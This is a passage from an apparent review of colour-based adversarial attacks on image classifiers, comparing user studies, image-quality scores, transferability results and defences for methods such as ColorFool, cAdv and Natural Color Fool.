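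The attacker's aim determines which objection matters. People who want to keep scene-recognition software from analysing their holiday photographs can accept images that look edited. But an insurer may reject a photograph submitted as proof of car damage if it looks edited.

Raters can also compare an altered image with its original and judge whether the two differ. Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier user studies measured only this. Recoloured images have difficulty passing such a test, since a blue car is easy to tell from a grey one beside it.

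### What the early quality scores measured

The earliest evidence came from NIMA (neural image assessment), a network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph's quality. It needs no original for comparison. Shamsabadi and colleagues found that ColorFool's ImageNet images had an average NIMA score of 5.23 or 5.24, depending on the classifier under attack, compared with 5.23 for the clean images. On photographs of places, ColorFool's images averaged 5.19 to 5.22, compared with 5.02 for the clean images.

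If the scores are taken literally, ColorFool improved the photographs of places. So did the hue-saturation shift, which averaged 5.05 or 5.06 on them, although Shamsabadi and colleagues call its colours unrealistic. On ImageNet, the shift lowered the score to about 4.80.

Yuan and colleagues used two versions of NIMA, one for technical quality and one for aesthetics. Natural Color Fool scored 4.939 on technical quality and 4.360 on aesthetics, 0.094 and 0.097 below the clean pictures. Adversarial colour enhancement had a slightly better technical score (5.008), and ColorFool had a slightly better aesthetic score (4.439). cAdv had the lowest technical score, 4.718, and even the hue-saturation shift scored higher than cAdv on both measures. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their attack does not destroy the perceived quality of the images and that its results "still look very natural".

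An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows why these scores are weak evidence. They took 1,000 photographs that people had rated as high quality and tried to lower NIMA's score to that of a low-quality picture. Two Instagram-style filters did this for fewer than 2% of the photographs. AdvCF, the later version of adversarial colour enhancement, adjusted the colours specifically to lower the score while staying close to the same two styles. It succeeded on only 25.6% of the photographs with one style and 39.3% with the other. Pixel noise succeeded on all of them, even when no value could change by more than one level out of 255.

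NIMA scores can therefore change a lot with noise that nobody can see, and only a little with colour changes that anyone can see. NIMA also predicts how good a picture looks, not whether its colours are plausible, so a purple lawn in a sharp, well-composed photograph may lower the score very little.

### Judging pictures in pairs

Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers saw a genuine picture and an altered one together for three seconds and had to pick the realistic one. If people can't tell the difference, they should choose the altered picture half the time. The study used 200 altered images per attack, and 598 workers completed at least one round.

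Workers chose cAdv's image 47.3% of the time when it used colour hints from four clusters, the setting Bhattad and colleagues recommend. They would do so at this rate if they spotted about 5% of the altered images and guessed on the rest. Hints from all eight clusters gave almost the same result, 47.6%, while hints from a single cluster, which constrain the colours less, gave 42.7%.

The comparison with pixel noise is good evidence that a smooth change of colour is harder to notice than noise of a similar size. People chose images from ordinary Lp-bounded attacks about 50% of the time, as expected for changes that are almost invisible. When Bhattad and colleagues let one of these attacks change values by up to about 88 levels out of 255, people chose its images only 33.2% of the time. They chose cAdv's images far more often, even though its largest changes averaged about 114 levels.

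However, the results for individual classes suggest that the two images in a pair often showed different objects. Workers chose cAdv's image 65% of the time for mergansers but only 30% for photocopiers. Images altered with nearly invisible noise showed the same pattern, at 75% and 27%. If each altered image had appeared beside its own original, workers should have chosen the noisy one close to 50% of the time in every class. They were probably often comparing, for example, an altered merganser with an unaltered photocopier, and preferring the merganser. The paper's count of 600 pairs from 200 altered images also suggests this.

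If so, people's preference for certain subjects could hide some of their doubts about colour. The averages still allow a rough comparison between attacks if each was tested on images with a similar mix of subjects. But Zhao and colleagues describe the study as measuring whether people can tell an image from its original, and it would then have measured something else.

Zhao and colleagues ran their own study on the same website, with AdvCF and three other attacks. Workers saw the original photograph at the top and two recoloured versions below it. They had to imagine sharing a picture on a platform such as Facebook and choose the version they found more visually acceptable. For each of the 222 photographs, Zhao and colleagues kept the answers of the ten workers who had done best on hidden control questions, which left 262 of the 346 participants.

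The table shows how often workers chose the attack in each row over the one in each column. ReColorAdv is the attack that limits how far each colour may move.

| Attack | Over ReColorAdv | Over cAdv | Over ColorFool | Over AdvCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 55.7% | – | 74.0% | 68.0% |
| ReColorAdv | – | 44.3% | 69.7% | 67.1% |
| AdvCF | 32.9% | 32.0% | 60.1% | – |
| ColorFool | 30.3% | 26.0% | – | 39.9% |

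ColorFool lost every comparison, despite being the only one of the four methods with a list of colours that people care about. These comparisons are the best human evidence on ColorFool, and they contradict the impression NIMA's scores give. Zhao and colleagues were promoting one of the rival methods, but ColorFool lost by more to cAdv and ReColorAdv, in which they had no stake.

The way Zhao and colleagues chose the images may have put ColorFool at a disadvantage. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the four attacks to fool other classifiers at similar rates, then used only photographs on which all four had fooled those classifiers. ColorFool usually stops at the first recolouring that fools the classifier it queries, so many of its images change very little. These mild images probably fool other classifiers less often. If so, the workers saw a selection of ColorFool's images that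 was more garish than its usual output.

These percentages also show only a relative preference. Workers preferred cAdv to ColorFool but could still have found both images strange. Because the original was in view, they may have picked the version closer to it. That would help explain the success of ReColorAdv, whose images Zhao and colleagues compare to faded pictures.

### Rating pictures one at a time

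Fazlija and colleagues built SCOOTER (published in 2025, revised in 2026) because they found that no earlier study of unrestricted attacks gave statistically sound results. They tested six attacks with 346 participants recruited through Prolific, a service for online studies. Three of the attacks change colours: the hue-saturation shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, redraw part or all of a picture using diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. They did not test ColorFool or adversarial colour enhancement.

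Participants had to read the digits in five colour-vision plates without a mistake, then find the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Fazlija and colleagues had made these edits by hand in an online photo editor so that the exercise wouldn't favour any attack. Of the 128 people they invited to rate the hue-saturation shift, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the pairs exercise, 5 failed later attention checks and 16 left for other reasons, so 74 remained. Natural Color Fool and cAdv had 61 raters each, and the diffusion attacks had 50 each.

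Each participant rated 106 pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), one at a time and with no time limit. Fifty were genuine, 50 were altered by a single attack, and six were attention checks, such as a heavily distorted picture or one with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Fazlija and colleagues drew the genuine and altered pictures independently, so a participant would rarely see both versions of the same photograph.

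The photographs came from a set of 2,966 ImageNet pictures. Fazlija and colleagues had removed any with watermarks, filters or more than one labelled object, and kept those that the classifier under attack recognised most confidently. This classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with small adversarial changes as well as clean ones, a method called adversarial training. It resists pixel changes of up to 4 levels out of 255 better than an ordinary network, so an attack has to change the picture more to succeed.

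| Attack | Success rate | Rating of altered pictures | Rating of genuine pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue-saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Natural Color Fool's average of −1.69 is close to the lowest possible rating of −2, so at most about 10% of its ratings can have been "probably real" or better. The same is true of cAdv. Natural Color Fool often put strong colours over the whole picture, and cAdv added distinct patches, much like the stains Zhao and colleagues had complained about.

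To pass, an attack's images needed an average rating within 0.2 points of the average for genuine images. Fazlija and colleagues checked this with an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test may find no difference simply because the study is too small. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the averages differ by more than 0.2 points, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. For all six attacks, the data easily ruled out that people rated altered images more than 0.2 points higher than genuine ones. But they gave no evidence against altered images being rated more than 0.2 points lower, with a p-value of 1.000 for every attack.

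Failing an equivalence test does not prove that people can tell the pictures apart, just as failing an ordinary test does not prove that two things are equal. Fazlija and colleagues are therefore imprecise when they call the failed tests significant evidence that the images are perceptible. Their conclusion is still safe, because the gaps are between 5 and 14 times the permitted margin, and a p-value of 1.000 in one direction means that a test for a difference in the other direction would give a p-value near zero.

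Fazlija and colleagues based the margin of 0.2 on how much the average rating of genuine pictures varies between groups of raters. They simulated millions of groups of 50 raters from their first three studies. In the study with the widest range, the average varied from 0.75 to 1.11, or about 0.18 points either side of the middle. The margin is therefore a poor guide to how large a difference would matter to an attacker. But the gaps are so large that all six attacks would have received the same verdict with a margin of 0.5 or even 1.

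Even the genuine pictures averaged only about 1, or "probably real". When the altered pictures were harder to spot, raters also trusted the genuine ones less. In the AdvPP study, the average for genuine pictures fell to 0.59, and participants spent about eight seconds on each picture instead of six. With Natural Color Fool, raters trusted the genuine pictures more, perhaps because its colours were so obvious that everything else looked real by comparison. The gap between the ratings of genuine and altered pictures is therefore a better guide to naturalness than the rating of the altered pictures alone.

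Comparing the attacks is harder, because raters saw only the images that had fooled the classifier. The hue-saturation shift, the oldest and simplest attack, succeeded on about 420 photographs, presumably the easiest to attack, while Natural Color Fool succeeded on more than 2,700. The hue-saturation shift's better rating may be partly due to this selection. A fairer comparison would use only photographs on which every attack succeeded. cAdv looks poor even allowing for this selection, since it fooled the classifier a third as often as Natural Color Fool and people rated its images about the same.

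### Why the studies disagree

Bhattad and colleagues found that people could hardly tell cAdv's images from genuine ones, while in SCOOTER people identified them with great confidence. The attack's settings can't explain the difference, because SCOOTER used the recommended 50 hints from four clusters. cAdv's task was even harder in the 2020 study in one respect, because it had to produce a particular wrong label, while in SCOOTER any wrong label counted.

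The studies gave raters very different instructions. Bhattad and colleagues asked which of two pictures was realistic. Fazlija and colleagues advertised their study under the title "How good are you at detecting modified images?" and offered a place on a leaderboard for correct answers. Their instructions listed Instagram and Snapchat filters, partial recolouring and unusual but consistent colours as modifications. Greyscale versions of photographs also counted, so raters who followed the rules would have to mark an ordinary black-and-white portrait as modified even if it looked natural to them.

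SCOOTER therefore tests whether a picture looks edited to someone who is looking for edits. This is an appropriate test for the several papers that claim their attack is imperceptible. It doesn't suit adversarial colour enhancement, whose inventors want the images to resemble filtered photographs, because those images would fail even if the attack worked exactly as intended.

Raters in SCOOTER also had more opportunity to find faults. They could look at each picture for as long as they liked, and they saw 50 images from the same attack, which is enough to learn what its stains or tints look like. A worker who has three seconds to look at two pictures may never notice a stain in a corner. But a pair always contains one genuine picture for comparison, while SCOOTER's raters judged each picture by itself.

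The classifier under attack probably matters a lot too. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, while Fazlija and colleagues attacked a hardened one, using the photographs it recognised most confidently, and suggest that this required more conspicuous changes. The choice of classifier should matter most for the hue-saturation shift, which stops at the first wrong label, and for cAdv, which stops once the classifier gives the wrong label with steady confidence. Natural Color Fool always runs all ten rounds, so its images might be nearly as colourful against a weaker network. Fazlija and colleagues also mention that earlier papers may have chosen flattering examples.

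Fazlija and colleagues argue that the choice of classifier does not drive their findings. They showed the altered images to four ordinary classifiers and counted how many each image fooled. For all three colour attacks, this number had almost no relation to the human ratings, with rank correlations between −0.03 and 0.08. For the diffusion attacks, the correlations were between −0.16 and −0.06. This suggests that an image doesn't have to look worse to fool more classifiers. But every image came from an attack on the hardened classifier, so the analysis can't show how the images would have looked if the attacks had faced an easier target. A better test would be to run cAdv and Natural Color Fool against an ordinary ResNet-50 and repeat the study with the same instructions.

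The studies also used different photographs, raters and websites, but these differences are unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. SCOOTER's participants had a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented, yet Fazlija and colleagues found no age group or sex whose ratings would have changed the conclusion.

None of the studies tested whether the images arouse suspicion in people who are not looking for alterations. Zhao and colleagues came closest with their question about sharing, but they showed workers the original and asked them to choose between two altered versions. A direct test could give people an unrelated task, such as writing captions for a mixture of genuine and recoloured pictures, and ask only afterwards whether anything had seemed odd. Pictures that look filtered would probably arouse less suspicion in such a test than pictures of objects in implausible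 colours, such as a blue banana.

The studies also assumed that people would still give each picture its original label. This is usually safe when the shapes don't change, but some labels depend on colour. One of SCOOTER's examples is a photograph from the class "green lizard". Natural Color Fool gave the lizard a strong red colour, so people might well call it something else.

### Whether a program can replace the raters

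A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues also looked for a cheaper substitute. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, instructions based on those for the human raters and had it rate each picture separately, which cost less than $5 per attack. GPT-4o gave the genuine pictures an average rating of 1.81, the hue-saturation shift −0.91, cAdv −1.41 and Natural Color Fool −1.50. It ranked the three colour attacks in the same order as people did, and rated between 89% and 95% of their images negatively.

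GPT-4o did less well on the diffusion attacks. It gave AdvPP's images an average rating of +0.50 and rated only 29% of them negatively, whereas people's ratings averaged −0.52. A model like this can therefore cheaply show that an attack's colours are too obvious, but a good score from it doesn't mean people would be fooled.

Fazlija and colleagues also ranked the attacks on eight standard measures of image quality and gave each attack points for its ranks. Natural Color Fool scored highest, with 31 of a possible 40 points, although people had rated it worst. The hue-saturation shift scored 21, cAdv 19, and AdvPP, which people had rated best, 17.

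They treat this as proof that such measures don't match human perception, but the different sizes of the image sets may explain part of the result. Seven of the eight measures compare the whole set of altered pictures with the whole set of genuine ones. Natural Color Fool's set contains nearly all the photographs, so it has almost the same mix of animals, tools and buildings as the genuine set. AdvPP's set contains only about 240 photographs, so its mix is bound to differ. On one of these measures, the Fréchet distance, the attacks with the best and worst success rates also have the best and worst scores, 147 and 1,865. Natural Color Fool may therefore have scored well partly because it succeeded so often.

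Measures that compare each altered picture with its own original avoid this problem, but they did not do much better. Of the 15 that Fazlija and colleagues tried, TOPIQ had the best result, a rank correlation of 0.46 with the human ratings for the hue-saturation shift. No measure got above 0.15 for Natural Color Fool or 0.17 for cAdv. This isn't surprising, since a measure of the distance from the original doesn't account for whether a change from red to green is on a wall or a face.

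*Semantic Color Naturalness Breaker* (Nii, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer measure that takes this difference into account. The Content-aware Color Distributional Distance (CaCDD) scores how far the colours in a picture are from those that its contents usually have. Nii, Waseda and colleagues developed it to alter grey pictures, such as manga panels, so that colorization networks give them absurd colours. It could also test recoloured photographs, because it needs no original for comparison.

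CaCDD relies on colour statistics for 3,032 kinds of thing, which Nii and colleagues collected from ImageNet's training photographs. For each kind, they summarise the usual a and b values as three overlapping clusters. To score a picture, software finds and labels the things in it, and then gives every labelled pixel the score

ln(1 + D) + λ·H

D is the squared distance between the pixel's colour and the usual clusters, measured in units of each cluster's spread. H runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the hue points in the wrong direction, but it counts for less if the pixel is nearly grey. λ is the weight of the hue term. The picture's score is the average over all labelled pixels, and a low score means the colours are plausible.

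A simplified example with one cluster and one axis shows how D works. Suppose bananas have an average b of 60 with a standard deviation of 10. A banana with b = 40 is two standard deviations away, so D is 4 and the first term is ln 5, or 1.6. A blue banana with b = −30 is nine standard deviations away, so D is 81 and the term is ln 82, or 4.4. The blue banana also gets the maximum H, because its hue is on the opposite side of the colour plane.

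CaCDD has 3,032 labels, far more than the four kinds of region ColorFool lists or the 150 classes in Natural Color Fool's library. It could also show how often Natural Color Fool's single colour map gives grass the colours meant for the sky.

CaCDD can miss unnatural colours because it averages over pixels, so a small but glaring error hardly affects it. If a green face covers 2% of the labelled pixels and scores 5, while the rest of the picture scores 1.3, the average rises only to 1.37. That is within the range of 1.25 to 1.41 that Nii and colleagues found for the unaltered outputs of three colorization networks. Reporting the worst region's score as well as the average would help. The measure also depends on correct labels and masks, and it can't detect a seam or a stain if the colours on both sides are plausible.

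CaCDD measures only whether colours are implausible, so a picture could pass and still look edited. Nii and colleagues tested it on 40 photographs, none of them from a recolouring attack, and left studies with human raters to future work. SCOOTER's published ratings of thousands of recoloured images would be a good way to test whether CaCDD's scores agree with people's judgements. An attacker could also use CaCDD's gradients to keep the score low while searching for colours that fool the classifier.

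## Whether freer recolouring transfers better to unseen classifiers

Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of earlier colour attacks to the limits those attacks place on colour. Shamsabadi and colleagues argue that an attack can keep natural colours and still transfer, and present ColorFool as an example.

An attack can be freer by recolouring more of the picture or by changing colours more strongly. Published results suggest that protecting a few kinds of region reduces transfer very little, while keeping the colour changes small reduces it a lot.

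### ColorFool with and without its list

The ColorFool paper provides the most direct evidence on regions by comparing ColorFool with ColorFool-r, the version without the protected list. The table shows how often the images changed the label given by an ImageNet classifier that the attack had not queried.

| Images made against | Shown to | ColorFool | ColorFool-r | Hue-saturation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
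| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 34.8% | 36.2% | 54.0% |
| ResNet-50 | AlexNet | 59.2% | 60.8% | 76.9% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 23.5% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-18 | AlexNet | 54.3% | 58.0% | 75.7% |
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 11.4% | 10.4% | 35.9% |
| AlexNet | ResNet-18 | 14.7% | 13.7% | 43.1% |

Removing the list raised transfer from ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 by 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 3,000 pictures. Across all three sets of pictures in the paper, ColorFool-r transferred better than ColorFool in 13 of 18 pairings, but its advantage never exceeded 3.7 points and averaged less than one point. The hue-saturation shift transferred better than ColorFool in 17 of the 18, by an average of about 18 points.

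Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the shift's success to large colour changes across the whole picture, including regions that are more informative to the classifier. But ColorFool-r can also recolour every region, and it hardly transfers better than ColorFool, so the size of the changes is a more likely explanation than their coverage.

Both attacks stop as soon as the label changes, but ColorFool starts with tiny shifts, while the hue-saturation shift can rotate the hue by any amount on its first try. ColorFool's final change is therefore often just strong enough to fool the classifier it is querying and may be too weak to fool another.

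If this is right, ColorFool's images should transfer worst when they are made against a classifier that is easy to fool, and they do. On ResNet-50, ColorFool's success rate was 22.3% with images made against ResNet-18, but only 11.4% with images made against the weaker AlexNet. Switching from ResNet-18 to AlexNet lowered the hue-saturation shift's rate much less, from 42.2% to 35.9%.

Results from Yuan and colleagues fit the same explanation. They made one set of images against ResNet-18 and another against Inception-v3, which is harder to fool. ColorFool's images from Inception-v3 transferred better to all seven of the other classifiers they tested with both sets. VGG-19's error rate, for example, was 31.8% on the images from Inception-v3 and 27.8% on those from ResNet-18. Inception-v3 isn't simply a better substitute, because VGG-19's error rate on cAdv's images fell from 40.8% to 23.4%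 when Inception-v3 replaced ResNet-18.

ColorFool and ColorFool-r both usually stop while their changes are still small, so comparing them shows only that the list reduces transfer little at that strength. Protecting people and lawns might reduce transfer more if the attack always used the full range of colours. The hue-saturation shift differs from ColorFool in more than the size of its changes, because it also alters lightness. A better test would run ColorFool and ColorFool-r for the same number of trials without stopping early, and compare how well their strongest images transfer.

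### Loosening the limit on one attack

ReColorAdv limits how far each colour may move, which allows a cleaner test of how the size of the colour change affects transfer. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues ran it with its usual limit and with one about three times as loose. They made all the images against Inception-V3 and compared them with images from cAdv and adversarial colour enhancement (ACE). The table gives the total pixel change (L2 norm) and how often the images fooled four other classifiers.

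| Attack | Total change | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv, usual limit | 18.9 | 9.8% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| cAdv | 20.5 | 30.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| ACE | 40.6 | 41.1% | 16.4% | 14.9% | 12.4% |
| ReColorAdv, looser limit | 47.5 | 31.2% | 15.6% | 13.6% | 10.8% |

With the looser limit, ReColorAdv's transfer more than tripled on every classifier. This is the strongest support for Yuan and colleagues' view that restrictions weaken colour attacks. However, Zhao and colleagues also increased the optimiser's step size, so the looser limit may not be the only cause of the improvement.

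Transfer also depends on the kind of change. cAdv altered the pictures about as much as ReColorAdv with its usual limit, yet it transferred 2.5 to 5 times as often. ACE changed the pictures less in total than ReColorAdv with its looser limit and still beat it on all four classifiers.

ACE transferred best overall, and cAdv did better only on DenseNet-121. But Zhao and colleagues ran cAdv with colour hints from all eight clusters, the setting that preserves the most colours.

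### Preserving more colours in cAdv

In *Big but Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations via Semantic Manipulation*, an early version of the cAdv paper, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) write that transfer drops as the attack takes its hints from more clusters. When images made against ResNet-50 were shown to ResNet-152, the attack succeeded 12.1% of the time with one cluster, 17.4% with two, 14.1% with four and 6.5% with eight.

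The decline is therefore not steady, since the freest setting did worse than the two in the middle. The last three percentages match 16, 13 and 6 pictures out of 92, which suggests the test was small. Only the drop at eight clusters looks large enough to take seriously. It implies that Zhao and colleagues' setting put cAdv at a disadvantage, since attacks with the recommended four clusters transferred about twice as often.

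In the main table of transfer results in the cAdv paper, the rows appear to name the attacked models and the columns the models that the images were tested on, although the caption says the reverse. Two ordinary Lp-bounded attacks appear only in rows labelled ResNet-50, which is the classifier that Bhattad and colleagues attacked in their tests of defences.

cAdv's larger, smoother changes transferred better than those of the Basic Iterative Method, an Lp-bounded attack. If the table's rows name the attacked model, cAdv's images made against ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 on 28.6% of pictures and VGG-19 on 31.0%. If the table is read as its caption describes, the figures are 18.1% and 22.9%. The average over all six pairs of different models is 26.1% either way. The Basic Iterative Method reached 17.3% and 13.0% in the ResNet-50 row.

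### The 2022 comparison

Yuan and colleagues made the widest comparison of the four methods, testing them on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. The table covers images made against ResNet-18. The first two columns give the error rate on VGG-19 and how far it exceeds the rate on clean pictures. The last two give the same figures averaged over all eight classifiers the attacks had not used, calculated from the individual results.

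| Attack | VGG-19 | Above clean error | Average of eight | Above clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 72.1% | 60.7 | 57.0% | 45.6 |
| Hue-saturation shift | 46.9% | 35.5 | 37.7% | 26.2 |
| cAdv | 40.8% | 29.4 | 40.6% | 29.1 |
| ReColorAdv | 39.9% | 28.5 | 34.5% | 23.1 |
| ColorFool | 27.8% | 16.4 | 24.5% | 13.1 |
| ACE | 26.0% | 14.6 | 21.5% | 10.1 |

Natural Color Fool won by a wide margin. It was also ahead on average with every other substitute, but on DeiT-S, a vision transformer, cAdv did better when the substitute was VGG-19 (32.9% against 30.7%) or another transformer.

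The order of the other attacks depends on the substitute. With Inception-v3, the hue-saturation shift caused an average error rate of 39.8%, ColorFool 29.8%, cAdv 25.1%, ACE 20.1% and ReColorAdv 18.8%. ACE is slightly ahead of ReColorAdv with Inception-v3 but well behind it with ResNet-18. Zhao and colleagues used only Inception-v3 as the substitute in their comparison, which probably made their own attack look better.

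The hue-saturation shift ignores what the picture shows and uses no gradients, but it did better than every later attack in the comparison except Natural Color Fool and, with some substitutes, cAdv. This is some evidence against the idea that plausible colours help transfer.

### How the counting rule changes the results

VGG-19 misclassified 114 of the 1,000 pictures before any attack, and the raw error rates in the 2022 comparison include those pictures. After the attacks, it misclassified 721 of Natural Color Fool's images and 260 of ACE's. If the original 114 stayed misclassified, Natural Color Fool caused 607 new errors and ACE caused 146. That is about 4.2 times as many, compared with 2.8 times using the raw rates.

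Subtracting the clean error can change which classifiers look vulnerable, though not the order of attacks on a single classifier. The images ColorFool made using ResNet-18 had similar error rates on Inception-v3 (28.1%) and VGG-19 (27.8%). But Inception-v3 misclassified 19.2% of the clean pictures, so the attack added only 8.9 points there, compared with 16.4 on VGG-19. On DeiT-S, the error rate rose from 5.8% on clean pictures to 9.2% under ColorFool, an increase of 3.4 points.

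For ACE's images from Inception-v3, Yuan and colleagues report an error rate of 24.1% on VGG-19, while Zhao and colleagues report a success rate of 14.9%. Much of the difference arises because Zhao and colleagues count only pictures to which both classifiers originally gave the same label. Under their method, an attack that did nothing would score zero. Without the 114 pictures that VGG-19 already got wrong, Yuan and colleagues' figure becomes 14.3% (127 new errors on 886 pictures).

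The same calculation for DenseNet-121 turns 18.6% into 11.6%, close to Zhao and colleagues' 12.4%. It fails for ResNet-50, where it gives 8.6% instead of 16.4%. The two groups may have used differently trained versions of that network.

The ColorFool paper counts any change of label as a success, so clean errors do not inflate its transfer rates either. For example, DeepFool images made against ResNet-50 changed ResNet-18's label in only 7.1% of cases, although ResNet-18 misclassified 35% of the clean images.

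Despite these differences, the two groups that tested both ColorFool and the hue-saturation shift found that the shift transferred about 1.9 times as well. For images made against ResNet-18 and shown to ResNet-50, Shamsabadi and colleagues found transfer rates of 22.3% for ColorFool and 42.2% for the shift. In the 2022 comparison, ColorFool added 15.4 points to the clean error and the shift added 29.5.

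### Natural Color Fool's other advantages

Natural Color Fool keeps searching for the image that the substitute classifier most clearly misclassifies, while ColorFool, cAdv and the hue-saturation shift stop at or soon after their first success. The 2022 comparison used each attack's default settings, so it tested the colour rules and the stopping rules together. Natural Color Fool's lead in that comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that freer recolouring transfers better.

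Simpler versions of Natural Color Fool help to separate the two. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, the best of 50 draws produced an average error rate of 34.3% and transferred better than every other attack except the hue-saturation shift. Yuan and colleagues credit this to their method's freedom to alter the whole image.

Even a single random draw transferred slightly better than cAdv and clearly better than ACE and ReColorAdv, although all three used Inception-v3's gradients. A large colour change evidently transfers better to unseen classifiers than a small one optimised for a different classifier.

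Using several substitute models at once improves transfer further. When Yuan and colleagues combined the scores of ResNet-18, VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2, the error rate that Natural Color Fool caused on ResNet-50 rose to 71.6%, from 66.7% with the best single substitute. On DenseNet-121, it rose from 55.3% to 63.5%. An attack fitted to three models at once is less able to exploit the peculiarities of any one of them.

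The dispute also concerns how the images look. ColorFool's inventors may be right that natural colours and transfer can go together, but their attack does not seem to be the best example, since it came last in a user study by Zhao and colleagues that compared attacks at similar transfer rates. Fazlija and colleagues found almost no relation between people's ratings of images and the number of classifiers fooled, so images don't have to look worse to transfer better.

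### Newer classifiers and vision-language models

Most of the classifiers in these tests date from 2012 to 2021. *TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack based on a diffusion model and gives a more recent comparison. It also tests CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches each of 1,000 text labels, and LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about pictures. The table gives error rates for images made against ResNet-50, including pictures that the models already got wrong.

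| Attack | EfficientNet-B7 | ViT-B/32 | Swin-B | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 11.1% | 3.8% | 30.6% | 6.9% |
| Natural Color Fool | 39.9% | 50.3% | 25.0% | 38.1% | 7.6% |
| cAdv | 35.7% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 39.6% | 8.6% |
| Hue-saturation shift | 30.1% | 34.0% | 17.3% | 37.0% | 7.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 25.9% | 22.7% | 14.6% | 34.6% | 7.3% |
| ColorFool | 23.9% | 24.2% | 7.1% | 33.9% | 6.4% |
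| ACA (diffusion) | 62.3% | 59.3% | 53.8% | 56.3% | 22.0% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 63.4% | 44.9% | 55.6% | 55.9% | 15.6% |

Among the colour attacks, the 2022 ranking has largely held on ordinary classifiers. Natural Color Fool is first, followed by cAdv and the hue-saturation shift, with ColorFool near the bottom. Xue and colleagues did not test ACE. ColorFool fooled ResNet-50 itself on only 67.3% of pictures, compared with 91.7% in its inventors' tests, so it may have been tested in an unfavourable setting.

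However, Natural Color Fool's lead over cAdv fell from almost 28 points on ResNet-152, a close relative of the substitute, to only 4 or 5 points on EfficientNet-B7 and Swin-B. Some of the attack's success in the older tests may therefore depend on substitutes and targets having similar weaknesses.

Natural Color Fool lost its advantage on CLIP. cAdv added 9.0 points to the clean error, Natural Color Fool 7.5 and the hue-saturation shift 6.4. When the images were generated using MobileNet-v2 instead, the hue-saturation shift added the most, at 9.1 points. If this test used the same 1,000 pictures as the others, these gaps are too small to rank the methods.

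None of the colour attacks had much effect on LLaVA-1.5. Natural Color Fool raised the error rate by 0.7 points with images made using ResNet-50 and 0.1 points with images made using MobileNet-v2, and ColorFool's images produced slightly fewer errors than the clean pictures. But the test was also easier, because Xue and colleagues could not fit all the labels into a prompt and instead asked LLaVA-1.5 whether each picture belonged to its correct category. A model that always said yes would have made no errors. LLaVA-1.5 is also a small model from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current multimodal models.

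The two diffusion attacks transferred better than every colour attack in nearly every case, although Natural Color Fool beat DiffAttack on ViT-B/32. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) gives similar results. Natural Color Fool transferred best among the attacks without a diffusion model, averaging 39.6% over four classifiers, but two versions of the paper's own attack scored 30.2 and 42.2 points higher.

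*NatADiff* (2025) attributes Natural Color Fool's lower transfer to its "limited attack surface". Yuan and colleagues made much the same criticism of earlier colour attacks. The diffusion attacks can alter colour, texture and details of shape, so their better transfer supports the general claim that freedom helps, but it doesn't show that a colour attack would transfer better without its remaining limits on colour.

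Xue and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on which changes an attack prefers. An ordinary attack looks for a change δ that makes a wrong label t likely while keeping δ small:

minimise over δ: −log p(t | x + δ) + λ‖δ‖

Here p is the substitute's probability for the label. The same objective can be written as

minimise over δ: −log [p(t | x + δ) · exp(−λ‖δ‖)]

In this form, the second factor is a prior that favours small changes whatever the picture shows. The substitute alone then determines which small change is chosen, so the image transfers only if the target has learned the same misleading features. Xue and colleagues replace this prior with an image generator trained on real pictures, hoping that its changes will contain features that many classifiers recognise.

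Natural Color Fool's library of real colours could help for the same reason. But the hue-saturation shift doesn't draw on real colours, and it transfers about as well as cAdv, which relies on a network trained on real photographs. Transfer therefore does not require realistic colours, though they may help.

All these results count any wrong label as a success. Large colour changes can make an unseen classifier give a wrong label much more easily than they can make it give the one the attacker chose. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), Natural Color Fool produced the chosen label on 0.9% of pictures for the vision transformer under attack, and on at most 0.13% for eight other models, some of them with defences. The diffusion attacks did far better on the attacked model, where DiffAttack reached 81.4%, but no attack in the comparison got above 1.5% on any of the other eight.

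## Which defences work and what they show about classifiers' use of colour

Most defences against adversarial images are designed to remove fine noise, because that is what Lp-bounded attacks add. Recolouring adds little fine noise, so these defences mostly fail against it. Converting pictures to greyscale and training the classifier on recoloured pictures both work better, but they make the classifier worse at recognising ordinary photographs. The greyscale results also show how much of each attack's success comes from colour.

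### Why noise filters leave a new colour in place

A median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of the values in its neighbourhood. Suppose every pixel in a 3 by 3 patch of wall has the value 100. If noise raises one pixel to 150, the median is still 100 and the filter removes the noise, but if an attack raises all nine pixels to 150, the median is also 150 and the filter keeps the change.

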